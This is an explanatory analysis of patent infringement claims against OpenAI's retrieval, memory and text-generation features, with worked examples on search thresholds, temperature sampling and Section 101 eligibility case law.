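Many Worlds says that four search controls, all described in OpenAI's developer documentation, set the scope of a contextual neighborhood. The relevance threshold is a number from 0 to 1, and File Search discards results that score below it. The result limit caps how many results come back. Reranking rescores the initial matches and reorders them. Hybrid search lets developers set the relative weight of meaning and keywords.

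Applied one at a time to the three documents, the controls work as follows:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.7 | Leaves A (0.96) and B (0.80), and removes C (0.60) |
| Limit of one | Leaves only A |
| Reranking | May put B ahead of A, so that a limit of one would then leave B |
| Hybrid search | May move C to the top if it contains a part number that the user typed |

The first row treats the score as cosine similarity. A reranker score could be on a different scale, so a threshold of 0.7 might keep more or fewer documents.

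The threshold is the closest match to the patent. Like the rule R > V − 1, it draws a boundary at a chosen degree of relatedness and includes everything inside. In the application, the boundary surrounds a topic that the user is "navigating", but Flinn and Moneypenny count entering a search term as navigating. "Neighborhood" was also an established term among engineers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neighborhood-Based Recommendation Methods* (Desrosiers and Karypis, 2011) covers techniques that rely on the users or items most similar to a given one. A judge who started from that meaning could accept the closest matches to a query as a neighborhood.

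OpenAI's best reply is that the application treats scope and selection separately. After the system finds candidates, it ranks them and delivers the highest-scoring ones, up to a set maximum. It can also apply a score threshold at this stage. A result limit in File Search resembles that final selection more than it resembles the scope setting, and reranking reorders results without setting a boundary.

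The distinction matters because the claim lists the neighborhood and the recommendation separately. In *Becton Dickinson v. Tyco* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that elements a claim lists separately are presumably distinct parts of the invention, so Many Worlds would have trouble if it identified the same list of search results as both. It could avoid this by treating everything above the threshold as the neighborhood, and the results that remain after reranking and the limit as the recommendation. In the example, A and B would be the neighborhood and A alone the recommendation.

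The word "recommendation" can probably include search results. A dependent claim in the 2012 publication, which adds details to a broader claim, covers a recommendation made in response to a search request. File Search gives its results to a language model before a person sees anything, but that probably doesn't matter. The application defines a user as a person or a computer system, so the model's software could be the recipient.

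### What ChatGPT infers about a user

The final premise of the '742 accusation is that OpenAI combines its search with inferences from past behavior. The application lists many kinds of behavior, including searches, purchases, ratings, saved items, messages, typing, the direction of a person's gaze and brain patterns, so what someone types into ChatGPT would easily qualify.

ChatGPT's Memory has two parts, according to OpenAI's help pages. Saved memories are short notes, such as "rides a touring bike", which ChatGPT writes at the user's request or when a detail seems useful. Users can read and delete them. The second part, available since April 2025, lets ChatGPT draw on past chats without a saved note. OpenAI gives fewer details about how this part chooses what is relevant.

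The application supports treating a note in words as an inference. Flinn and Moneypenny list "self-profiling", in which people state their own interests or skills, as one of the behaviors from which a system can infer preferences. The claim as filed also requires only "an inference" and does not require it to be a number.

The requirement of a "plurality" of behaviors is harder to meet. If a customer says "remember that I ride a touring bike" and ChatGPT saves the sentence, it has recorded a single act, and it's doubtful that this is an inference at all. The use of past chats fits the claim better. If ChatGPT concludes from ten chats about panniers, maps and campsites that the customer enjoys touring, it has drawn an inference from many behaviors. Many Worlds will probably need internal documents to show how ChatGPT reaches such conclusions.

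Memory fits the narrower claim with the affinity vector less well. That claim requires several values, each connecting the user with an object in the neighborhood. "Rides a touring bike" is not a list of values for the documents in a vector store. Many Worlds can note that the application allows relationships to be "high", "medium" or "low" as well as numerical, so a note that someone is "very interested in touring" might express a high value. Touring is a subject, and the claim as filed requires values between the user and objects, but the application lets a topic count as an object, so the argument isn't hopeless.

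### The '433 patent and interest by topic

The '433 accusation depends more directly on scores, because Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI's relevance scores are inferences of a user's interest in each topic. Flinn and Moneypenny described a similar scheme in a continuation of the '742 application, filed a week before the '742 patent issued. (A continuation adds new claims to an earlier description.) Their system assigns affinity values to content based on either behavior, such as tagging, or automatic analysis. It can also use inferred affinities between the user and topics to choose recommendations.

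The '742 application shows how such a system could calculate interest. Suppose a customer opens a brake manual ten times and a general repair guide four times. The manual relates to "brakes" by 0.8 and the guide by 0.3. The weighted number of visits is:

10 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3 = 9.2

A topic with hundreds of documents would collect more visits than a small one, so the system divides the weighted visits by the number of related documents. It then multiplies the result by the square root of the weighted visits, which stops a topic with little activity from scoring too high. With two related documents, the result is (9.2 / 2) × √9.2, or about 14. The system scales this figure against the customer's highest for any topic to give a score of up to 30. If the highest is 28, "brakes" earns 15 points. Saving related items can add up to 40 points, visiting the topic's own page up to 20, and subscribing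 to the topic 10, for a maximum of 100.

These interest values can then affect how the system ranks documents. One of the ranking factors multiplies the user's interest in each topic by the document's relevance to that topic and adds the results. Suppose the brake manual's relevance is 0.8 for brakes and 0.3 for wheels, while a wheel guide's is 0.1 and 0.9. Two customers would get these scores:

| Customer's interests | Brake manual | Wheel guide |
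|---|---|---|
| Brakes 0.9, wheels 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Brakes 0.1, wheels 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

The scores differ because the customers differ, even though neither has typed a query. By contrast, File Search's documented scores measure how well a passage matches a query, so if both customers send "how do I stop the squeaking?" to the same store with the same settings, they should get the same results.

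Memory could change that, because OpenAI's help pages say that ChatGPT Search can use memories when it rewrites a question for the web. If a customer has a saved note about touring, their question could become a query about touring bikes, and the scores of the results would partly reflect past behavior. This is probably Many Worlds' best argument that OpenAI infringes the '433 patent. It still has a gap, because the score would measure how well a page matches the rewritten query and would not itself estimate the customer's interest in touring.

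Many Worlds might argue that a sentence about a user's interests is equivalent to a set of topic scores, because both help the system choose suitable content. But the two differ substantially, because software can multiply and add scores as the inventors described, whereas a language model has to interpret a sentence. If the granted claim requires a value for each topic, treating any useful sentence as equivalent could also eliminate that element, which *Warner-Jenkinson* forbids. The argument would be stronger if ChatGPT kept numerical interest scores that OpenAI doesn't disclose.

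### Whether one product combines the elements

To prove infringement, Many Worlds must find every element of a patent claim in one system or process. It can't combine the search controls from a developer tool with the inferences from a separate consumer product. The table compares the accused products, as OpenAI has described them, with the three main parts of the '742 accusation.

| Product | Content it searches | Control over scope | Use of past behavior |
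|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Stores and File Search | Files that a developer uploads | Thresholds, limits and search weights | None, unless the developer adds it |
| Memory | Saved notes and past chats | No threshold for the user to set | Yes |
| Projects | A project's files and chats | The user chooses what to include | Memory, which can be limited to the project |
| ChatGPT Search | Web pages | No threshold for the user to set | Memory can affect the query |
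| Shopping Research | Product information from the web | The user states a budget and preferences | Memory, and reactions to suggested products |
| Deep Research | Web pages and files | The user can choose sources | Unclear |

File Search has the best-documented controls but no documented profile of the person asking. The consumer products have a documented profile, but their controls are poorly documented. ChatGPT may well use thresholds and limits internally, and the first claim as filed doesn't require the user to set them, though another claim in the same publication does. Many Worlds would therefore prefer the broader first claim, if it survived in that form, and would look for the internal settings in OpenAI's source code.

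Projects and Shopping Research are the most promising targets. A project can contain a customer's files, earlier chats about them and a memory limited to that project. If ChatGPT searches the files with a vector store and uses the earlier chats to decide what to retrieve, the project combines most of the claimed elements. But if the files are short enough for the model to read in full, there may be no search and no neighborhood.

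Shopping Research comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a recommendation. When OpenAI introduced the tool in November 2025, it said that shoppers could mark a product "Not interested" or ask for "More like this", and that the tool would adjust its research. Several such reactions are clearly a plurality of usage behaviors. Whether there is a fuzzy network is doubtful, because the tool gathers product information from the web, and OpenAI hasn't said that the tool arranges products by how related they are to one another.

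Users can turn Memory off, but that might not protect OpenAI from a system claim. In *Finjan v. Secure Computing* (2010), the Federal Circuit upheld a finding that security software infringed system claims even though some of its features were locked when customers bought it, because the code for those features was already there. A method claim, by contrast, requires someone to carry out the steps. The '742 patent's first method claim, as filed, consists of invoking the scope function and "receiving a recommendation", which describes the user's actions more naturally than OpenAI's.

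A developer could also supply the missing elements. An online bicycle shop might keep its manuals in a vector store, set a threshold, and build each query from the customer's past purchases. This would combine search controls with inferences from behavior, and Many Worlds could accuse OpenAI of inducing the shop to do so. Many Worlds would still have to prove that the vector store is a fuzzy network, that OpenAI knew of the patent, and that OpenAI encouraged this combination. Instructions for setting a threshold would not be enough if OpenAI never told developers to personalize the search.

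## Controlled text generation and the '202 and '388 patents

The '202 and '388 patents concern software that generates text, whereas the '603, '742 and '433 patents concern finding or recommending existing content. Under the '202 patent, Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI's software chooses words to suit a particular user, and under the '388 patent, that OpenAI lets users adjust how random the choice of words is. The elements discussed here come from IPWatchdog's summary of the accusations and, for the '202 patent, also from the patent's abstract.

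### How a language model chooses its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from eCampusOntario's *How do chatbots synthesize sentences*, a chapter of a linguistics textbook, the model gives high probabilities to "delicious" and "moist" after the words "This cake is", and low ones to "crunchy" and "hairy".

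The finished sentence doesn't show these choices. In USC's *Token prediction exercise 2* (2026), students click on any word in a generated sentence to see the ranked alternatives, some of them nearly as likely as the word the model used. *Let's Bisect an LLM* (2025), a blog post, charts the 16 most likely tokens at each step of a reply from GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Most software discards these probabilities as soon as it has picked a token, so Many Worlds would probably need OpenAI's source code, not records of old chats, to prove how the selection works.

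The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities is called softmax. With a temperature T, the probability of a token with score s is:

probability = e^(s/T) / (the sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose a model has written "Check your brake" and has only three candidates: "pads" with a score of 2, "cable" with 1 and "lever" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the three powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "pads" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Other temperatures give different results:

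| Temperature | "pads" | "cable" | "lever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Two of the rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) A low temperature favors the most likely token, and a high one shifts probability toward the others, but the tokens' ranking never changes. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software handles that setting by always choosing the most likely token.

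According to a University of New Mexico lesson, most applications use a temperature of 1 by default, and the common description of temperature as a "creativity dial" is questionable. The '388 accusation concerns control over the random choice, whether or not that control makes the writing more creative.

A second control, top-p sampling, removes unlikely tokens before the software chooses one. The software keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 and the temperature is 1, "pads" and "cable" together reach 0.91, so the software drops "lever" and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 2, the first two total less than 0.9, so "lever" stays in.

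### The '202 patent and words chosen for one user

*Inferential-based communications method and system* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2020) describes two sets of values. The first comes from analyzing text and represents how relevant its "textual elements" are. The second comes from a user's behavior and represents the user's interest or expertise in various topics. The system uses both sets to select words for a message to the user.

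Suppose a shop's repair guide gives "brake pads" a relevance of 0.8 and "spokes" a relevance of 0.7. From a customer's past visits, the system infers an interest of 0.9 in brakes and 0.2 in wheels. If it multiplies each term's relevance by the customer's interest in that topic, "brake pads" gets 0.72 and "spokes" gets 0.14, so the system might write "Your brake pads may need replacing." A customer with the opposite interests would read about spokes. If the system also had values for expertise, it might write "caliper" to a mechanic and "the part that squeezes the wheel" to a beginner. The abstract doesn't specify multiplication or any other formula, though it mentions Bayesian and statistical learning methods for analyzing the text.

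According to IPWatchdog, Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI's servers do all of this and also apply "enforced syntactical rules" when they select words.

#### Two sets of values

File Search's relevance scores don't seem to match the abstract, because they rate passages against a question, while the abstract describes values for elements of a text in relation to that text's content. Many Worlds could instead point to attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. The model computes these weights from the text, and they could be described as the relevance of the text's parts.

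The second set of values is a bigger problem for Many Worlds. ChatGPT's saved memories are sentences, not scores for topics, so the objection to the '433 accusation applies here too. Attention doesn't solve this problem, because when ChatGPT adds the note "rides a touring bike" to the model's context, the model processes it in the same way as a retrieved passage, and each attention weight can depend on both. OpenAI can argue that a single calculation over mixed text is not two sets of values, one from content and the other from behavior.

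Many Worlds might reply that the weights on the note's tokens are the second set. However, these weights measure how much particular words affect one step of writing, and they change at the next step. The accusation, as reported, is that OpenAI "maintains" topic values, which suggests that the values last. This element looks difficult to prove unless OpenAI keeps undisclosed interest scores.

#### Whether learned grammar is a set of rules

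ChatGPT nearly always writes grammatical English, and Many Worlds can argue that it must therefore follow syntactical rules. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) offers some support by showing that much of a sentence's grammatical structure can be recovered from the numbers inside BERT. A model can evidently learn grammar without a programmer writing it down.

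OpenAI would answer that the model has no separate grammar to apply. It gives each token one score, which reflects grammar, meaning and everything else it has learned. In eCampusOntario's example, "hairy" is as grammatical as "moist" after "This cake is", but it gets a low score because cakes are rarely hairy.

The word "enforced" strengthens OpenAI's argument. Suppose that after "The brakes", the model assigns "are" 600 times the probability of "is". Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces that ratio to its square root, about 24. The ungrammatical word is now much more likely, although the model has not changed. A rule that weakens when someone changes a setting is not enforced in the ordinary sense.

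OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature, introduced for developers in August 2024, does enforce syntax. It makes a model's answer fit a format that the developer specifies, so that other software can read it. OpenAI explained at the time that it converts the format into a formal grammar and, at each step, rules out every token that would break the grammar. Those tokens effectively have a probability of zero at any temperature. IPWatchdog's account doesn't mention Structured Outputs, but the feature fits "enforced syntactical rules" better than ordinary chat does.

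OpenAI could respond that this grammar governs brackets, quotation marks and field names, while the patent is about sentences. The inventors' other work supports this argument. *Adaptive recommendation explanations* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2015) describes explanations made of a "syntactical structure" and phrases that the system selects according to behavior. That sounds like a template with blanks for the software to fill in, such as "We suggest [item] because you [action]". If a judge reads the '202 patent's rules the same way, neither ordinary chat nor Structured Outputs fits them well.

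The 2015 patent would carry less weight than the '202 patent's own description. The '202 abstract uses the term "rules", which is broader than "structure". These rules can govern how words are selected, how they are arranged, or both. They are optional in the abstract, but the accusation includes them, which suggests that the claim Many Worlds is relying on requires them.

### The '388 patent and a setting for randomness

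According to Patent Leaderboard, the '388 application appeared on October 24, 2024. By then, developers had been setting the temperature of OpenAI's models for years. As with the '603 patent, the inventors could have drafted the claims with existing products in mind.

The accusation has four main parts:

| Accusation, as reported | What OpenAI documents | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Offers documented sampling controls to the user | Temperature and top-p for developers, with some models excluded | Who the user is, and which products count |
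| Applies the user's setting when it selects tokens | A higher temperature makes the output more random | Whether a temperature of 0 counts |
| Generates successive syntactical elements, each depending on the last | Models generate text token by token | Whether a token is a syntactical element |
| Delivers a message whose theme comes from a vector representation of a retrieved content object | File Search finds text with embeddings, then gives the model the text | Whether the theme comes from the vector |

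#### Who supplies the setting

OpenAI's developer reference lists temperature as an optional number from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. ChatGPT has no such control. Its users can choose a personality or ask for a more imaginative answer, but those choices change the text the model reads. That can change the scores the model produces, and so put "cable" ahead of "pads". Temperature rescales the scores after the model has produced them, which never changes their order. It would therefore be hard to argue that a personality is equivalent to a sampling control.

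ChatGPT presumably uses some temperature, but OpenAI chooses it. Many Worlds has one unusual argument for calling that a user's setting. *Streams of Attention Method, System, and Apparatus* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2016) counts computer systems as users, as the '742 application does, and adds that the term can represent the adaptive system itself. If the '388 patent uses the same definition, OpenAI's own software might count as a user. But a judge would probably hesitate to accept that a company can supply a "user's" setting to itself, since this would leave the word with almost no meaning.

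The developer interface is a much better target, but it doesn't offer the control for every model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, often don't accept it. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2, the December 2025 model accepts temperature and top-p only when the developer turns reasoning off, and the original GPT-5 models return an error if a request includes either setting. Newer models may have different rules. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released a month before the '388 patent issued, accepts a temperature and can use File Search, so at least one combination of products has both the control and the retrieval.

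Developers can still adjust reasoning models in other ways, such as by setting how much the model reasons or how long its answers are. Neither setting directly controls the random choice among tokens. If the '388 claims require that control, Many Worlds' case could shrink as customers move to reasoning models.

Many Worlds must also show that customers use the setting, at least for a method claim. *Noise, seed, and the melody*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests sending the same prompt repeatedly while changing only the temperature, top-p or the seed, a number that helps make random choices repeatable. OpenAI's request logs would be far better evidence, because they could show how many customers set a temperature and searched their files in the same request.

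Some of those customers will have chosen 0. According to the University of New Mexico lesson, guides usually recommend low temperatures for factual tasks, and answering questions from a company's manuals is a factual task. At 0 the software makes no random choice, so OpenAI could argue that nothing "probabilistic" is left to tune. Many Worlds would reply that the model still computes probabilities and the software picks the highest. *Let's Bisect an LLM* used a temperature of 0 for its chart, and the model still produced a probability for each alternative. Which argument is right depends on whether "probabilistic" in the claim describes the selection or only the numbers behind it.

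#### Whether a token is a syntactical element

OpenAI could argue that a token that is only a fragment of a word, such as "eur" from "derailleur", has no role in a sentence's syntax. The inventors' related applications offer some support for this argument. *Self-Referential Semantic-based Method, System, and Device* describes chains made of a subject, a predicate and an object, which are units of grammar. *Adaptive computer-based personalities*, a patent on software that adapts its conversational style to the people it addresses, describes sentences made from "syntactically structured phrases" that the software may select at random.

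But *Streams of Attention* uses "syntactical elements" very broadly. In its first claim, a system selects these elements based on probabilities, and in a dependent claim, the elements can correspond to groups of pixels in an image. If a label for part of an image counts as a syntactical element, a piece of a word probably does too.

OpenAI might gain little even if the judge required whole words. Suppose a model generates "derailleur" as three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98. The probability of the word is their product, about 0.44. The model has still selected the word probabilistically, and the next word will depend on it. A language model uses all the earlier text, not just the last element, but that text includes the last element, so the difference doesn't matter unless the claim excludes using the rest.

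#### Answers without retrieved text

If a customer asks for a limerick about bicycles and the model writes one from its training alone, there is no retrieved content object, so the answer falls outside the accusation as reported, at any temperature setting. Treating the model's training as equivalent to a retrieved document would remove the word "retrieved" from the claim, which *Warner-Jenkinson* doesn't allow. A large share of ordinary chat therefore probably falls outside this patent.

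Many Worlds would have trouble proving the last element from public documents in two other cases. In the first, a customer pastes a manual into the chat, and the model processes all of it without a search. In the second, ChatGPT Search retrieves web pages, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the search tool represents them as vectors.

Even a File Search answer may not fit the claim. The model receives a passage's text, not its embedding, so OpenAI can argue that the theme of the answer comes from the text and not from a vector. Many Worlds could reply that the theme derives indirectly from the vector, since a different vector would have led to a different passage. It could also reply that a language model turns the text it reads back into vectors before doing anything else, but those vectors represent individual tokens in context, and the claim seems to require a vector that represents the content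 object.

The theme might also come from the customer. Someone who asks "how do I stop my brakes squealing?" has already chosen the theme, and the retrieved manual supplies details. If the customer instead asks "what does this month's safety notice warn about?", the theme comes from the notice, which could be about brakes or wheels. The second kind of question fits the accusation better. Under *Bell*, occasional answers to such questions could be enough to show infringement.

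### When a customer performs one of the steps

If the '388 claim covers a method whose first step is "supplying a setting", a developer would perform that step and OpenAI would perform the rest, so neither would carry out the whole method. Lawyers call this divided infringement.

The leading case, *Akamai v. Limelight*, concerned a method of delivering web pages quickly by keeping copies of their content on a network of servers. Limelight ran the network but left one step of the method, tagging the content to be delivered, to its customers. A jury awarded Akamai more than $40 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because Limelight had not performed every step. After the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling on inducement, the case returned to the Federal Circuit, which restored the verdict in 2015. The court found that Limelight directed or controlled its customers because its contract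 required them to do the tagging if they wanted to use the service, and Limelight told them how.

OpenAI's position is better than Limelight's was because OpenAI does not make setting the temperature a condition of using its service. If a customer doesn't set one, the software uses the default and still returns an answer.

Many Worlds could define the benefit more narrowly. The rule in *Akamai* also applies when a company makes a particular benefit depend on performing a step, and a developer who wants output at a temperature of 0.2 has to request that temperature. OpenAI also dictates how the developer performs the step, since it specifies the setting's name and permitted range. The Federal Circuit let a similar theory proceed in *Travel Sentry v. Tropp* (2017), a dispute over luggage locks that airport screeners could open with special keys. The screeners could open the bags without breaking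 the locks only by performing the last steps of the patented method, and the court held that a jury could attribute those steps to the company that supplied the keys. Many Worlds would have an arguable case, though a weaker one than Akamai's.

It may not need the argument. If the claim step is "receiving a setting from a user", OpenAI's server performs that step, and one company performs every step. The Federal Circuit drew this distinction in *SiRF Technology v. ITC* (2010), a case about satellite navigation. Customers had to switch on their devices before the method could run, but the claims listed no action by customers, so the court held that SiRF itself performed the method. IPWatchdog's summary describes only actions by OpenAI, which exposes the controls, applies the setting, generates the text and delivers it. That suggests the inventors wrote the claim in terms of the system's actions.

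A claim written that way could still cause trouble for Many Worlds if it requires the same user to supply the setting and receive the message. When a bicycle shop builds a chatbot, for example, its developer chooses the temperature, but a customer reads the answer. Many Worlds could argue that the shop's software is the user, since it sends the setting and receives OpenAI's response before passing it on. The broad definition of "user" in the inventors' other applications would help Many Worlds more here than it does with ChatGPT.

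Divided infringement is less of an issue for the '202 patent, because Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI's own servers analyze the text, maintain the topic values and select the words. It would become an issue if Many Worlds relied on customers' applications to supply the missing topic values. For example, a shop could calculate each rider's interests from past purchases and include the scores in its request to OpenAI. The application would then have real topic values, but the shop would have produced them, and OpenAI doesn't require its customers to do so.

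## Whether the claims are a kind of thing that can be patented

A patent claim is invalid if it covers something that nobody can patent, and OpenAI would not be liable for infringing an invalid claim even if ChatGPT contained every element of it. Section 101 of the Patent Act limits the kinds of things that can be patented, a requirement called eligibility. It is separate from the requirements that an invention be new and not obvious. IPWatchdog called an eligibility challenge in this case "virtually guaranteed". The defense is common against software patents, partly because a judge can sometimes accept it before the expensive stages of a lawsuit begin.

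### The two-step test

Section 101 allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter. Software can qualify as a process, or as a machine programmed to carry one out. But the Supreme Court has long excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. It regards them as basic tools of research, and a patent on one could block more invention than it encourages.

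Nearly every invention uses an abstract idea, so courts have to distinguish a patent on a use of the idea from a patent on the idea itself. The invention in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) was a way of molding rubber. A computer kept measuring the temperature inside the press, recalculated the curing time with a well-known equation, and opened the press at the right moment. The Supreme Court found the claims eligible because they covered a process for curing rubber and left everyone else free to use the equation for other things.

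In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), by contrast, the Court unanimously held that the claims were ineligible. The patents dealt with the risk that one side of a financial trade pays and the other doesn't. A computer acted as a middleman, kept a running record of what each side could afford, and let through only the trades that both could complete. The Court reasoned that using a middleman is an old business practice and that the computer did nothing beyond ordinary record-keeping and sending instructions.

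*Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a summary by the World Intellectual Property Organization, quotes the test that the U.S. Supreme Court applied. A judge first asks whether the claim is "directed to" an abstract idea or another excluded category. If it isn't, the claim is eligible. Otherwise, the judge examines the claim's elements, separately and "as an ordered combination", for an "inventive concept" that makes the claim significantly more than a patent on the idea. The Court declined to define "abstract idea", so judges mostly compare a claim with those in earlier decisions.

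IPWatchdog's account of the complaint refers to "Step 2B", the USPTO's name for the second step of *Alice*. Patent examiners follow a longer version of the test. At Step 1, they check that the claim is to a process, machine, manufacture or composition. At Step 2A, they decide whether the claim recites an abstract idea and, if so, whether it puts the idea to a practical use. At Step 2B, they look for the inventive concept. A claim can "recite" an equation, as the rubber patent did, without being "directed to" it in the courts' sense.

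The USPTO issued the '742 patent three months before *Alice*, so the examiner never applied that decision. A court would still apply *Alice* to the claims, because courts use current law regardless of when a patent was issued.

### OpenAI's likely argument and the two replies

OpenAI's argument would probably have four premises:

1. Collecting information, analyzing it mathematically and presenting the result is an abstract idea.
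2. Finding similar texts, or recommending things that suit a person's interests, is an example of this.
3. The processors, databases and neural networks in the claims are ordinary technology doing its ordinary work.
4. An abstract idea carried out with ordinary technology is not eligible.

Many Worlds can't dispute the last premise, which is the holding of *Alice*. The first premise also has strong support. In *Electric Power Group v. Alstom* (2016), the Federal Circuit rejected claims to monitoring a power grid by gathering data from many places, analyzing it and displaying the results. In *SAP v. InvestPic* (2018), it rejected claims to a statistical analysis of investments and added that the mathematics would be abstract even if it were brilliant.

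Many Worlds disputes the two remaining premises with alternative arguments, which the federal rules allow even when they are inconsistent. It contends that its claims don't cover the mere idea of finding or recommending things, because they require specific computer architectures, such as fuzzy networks and vector representations. If the judge disagrees, Many Worlds argues that the claims still have an inventive concept because the inventors combined the elements in a new way, even if each element was familiar.

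*BASCOM v. AT&T* (2016) supports the fallback argument. The patent covered filtering websites, for example to keep employees off certain pages. Filtering is an abstract idea, and filters, servers and user accounts were well known. But the inventors put the filter on an internet provider's server while letting each user customize it, which combined the advantages of two older arrangements. The Federal Circuit held that an unconventional arrangement of conventional parts could be an inventive concept.

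But the arrangement has to appear in the claim. In *ChargePoint v. SemaConnect* (2019), about networked charging stations for electric cars, the same court refused to give credit for technical details that the patent described but did not claim. This could hurt Many Worlds, which complains that older systems couldn't explain their recommendations. RPX, a company that tracks patent litigation, reproduces the granted claims of the '433 patent on its page *Integrated search and adaptive discovery system and method*. None of the patent's three independent claims requires the system to explain anything.

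### Decisions on similar software

#### Improvements to the computer itself

*Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016) is one of the best-known victories for a software patent on this issue. An ordinary database keeps a shop's customers in one table and its goods in another. Enfish's claims covered a database that kept every kind of record in a single table, whose columns were defined by rows of the same table. The Federal Circuit asked whether the claims focused on an improvement in how computers work or merely used a computer as a tool. It found an improvement because the table was easier to set up, faster to search and used less memory, so the claims passed at the first step.

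The '742 patent is probably the closest of the five to Enfish's. Many Worlds can present the fuzzy network as a better data structure than the hierarchies that Flinn and Moneypenny criticized. OpenAI can answer that Enfish claimed a particular way of storing data, while the '742 application allows relational databases, flat files, linked lists and several other familiar formats. On this view, the inventors added only information about how strongly things are related, and information is abstract.

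The more technically and specifically Many Worlds describes a "fuzzy network", the more its claim resembles the table in Enfish, but the harder it becomes to show that OpenAI's vector stores contain such a network.

*McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016) is another helpful precedent. Animators used to match a character's mouth to recorded speech by eye, adjusting the face at key moments. McRO's claims covered software that did this with rules relating speech sounds and their timing to facial positions. The Federal Circuit held the claims eligible because the software didn't merely speed up what the animators had done. Zuchniarz (2024), a comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, argues that the reasoning in *McRO* would allow patents on many AI methods, though much of the court's later case law would not.

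Many Worlds could use *McRO* to defend the '202 patent, since the accusation under that patent includes "enforced syntactical rules". One weakness in the comparison is that the claims in *McRO* described how the rules connected the sounds to the face, whereas the '202 abstract mentions rules of syntax without setting any out.

#### Recommendations from past behavior

The decision that most threatens the '742 and '433 patents is *Broadband iTV v. Amazon* (2024). One patent in that case covered a television guide that used a viewer's history to suggest categories of video. The Federal Circuit held that this was an abstract idea, much like the targeted advertising and tailored web pages in its earlier cases. It found no inventive concept because the claim used conventional components in a conventional way. The guide's suggestions were recommendations based on viewing history, which is a usage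 behavior in Flinn and Moneypenny's sense.

Many Worlds can cite *Weisner v. Google* (2022) in response. Sholem Weisner had four patents on recording the places people visit. Two claimed little more than keeping the record, and the Federal Circuit held them ineligible as a digital travel log. The other two used the record to improve search results, for example by favoring restaurants visited by someone whose travels resembled the searcher's. The court considered these abstract too, but found the claims specific enough at the second step that the trial judge should not have dismissed that part of the case. One of the three judges would have rejected all four patents.

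*Weisner* involved ranking places by the habits of similar people, which is close to collaborative filtering, so it shows that a personalization claim can survive an early challenge. It doesn't show that such a claim is ultimately eligible, because the ruling only let Weisner's case continue, whereas the judge in *Broadband iTV* had already seen the evidence. Weisner's claims also specified whose history counted and how it affected the results, while the television guide simply drew on the viewer's history.

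#### Machine learning in a new field

*Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, decided on April 18, 2025, was the Federal Circuit's first decision on whether applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is eligible for a patent. Recentive's four patents covered scheduling live events and deciding which programs television stations should show. The claims involved training a model on past events, having it generate a schedule, and updating the schedule as circumstances changed, according to *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, a summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler.

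Recentive argued that training produced a customized algorithm for each job. The court replied that repeated training on new data is how machine learning works. The patents didn't depend on any particular model. *Not A Categorical Ban*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, notes that their description allowed any suitable machine learning technique. It also didn't help Recentive that the software was faster than a person, or that nobody had used machine learning for this purpose before.

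The court limited its holding to patents that apply generic machine learning to new data "without disclosing improvements to the machine learning models". An inventor who makes a model train faster or forget less can still get a patent. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, Recentive objected that the court had confused eligibility with novelty. The objection has some force, because whether a model was already known sounds like a question about novelty. But the decision stands, and it binds the judge in Marshall. The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it on December 8, 2025, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025).

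OpenAI has already won a case on patent eligibility. In May 2026, a federal judge in Northern California dismissed a suit by a company called MITII over Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video app. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported that the judge found MITII's patents covered an abstract idea and lacked an inventive concept. One of the patents claimed a system in which one device sends a message, a server turns it into animated speech and a second device plays it, according to Ex Parte, a site that summarizes patent complaints. The ruling doesn't bind a Texas judge, and MITII's claims are not much like Many Worlds'.

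### Testing a vector-search claim

The '603 accusation, as IPWatchdog paraphrased it, describes a search that compares neural embeddings by cosine similarity and returns the best matches.

OpenAI would say that the claim is essentially arithmetic. The worked example with documents A, B and C took three short calculations, and using 256 numbers per document instead of two only makes them longer. Embedding the texts supplies the numbers, and returning the content reports the answer. Described this way, the claim looks like the ones in *SAP* and *Electric Power Group*. The neural network doesn't change that, because under *Recentive* using a known kind of model in a new setting doesn't make a claim patentable.

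A patent examiner reasoned in this way when rejecting an application from Samsung. IP Author's *System and Method for Processing Embeddings*, a page in a database of patent office decisions, reproduces the rejection, which followed arguments Samsung submitted in December 2025. Samsung's claims involved two storage devices, each with an accelerator chip that compares a query's embedding with the embeddings stored beside it. The examiner treated the comparison as a mathematical calculation, the storing and sending of embeddings as "mere necessary data gathering", and the final delivery of documents as insignificant.

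The examiner rejected Samsung's claims even though they specified more hardware than the '603 accusation does. The example has limited weight, though, because the rejection was not final and the same office had granted the '603 patent in May 2025, presumably after another examiner considered the same question.

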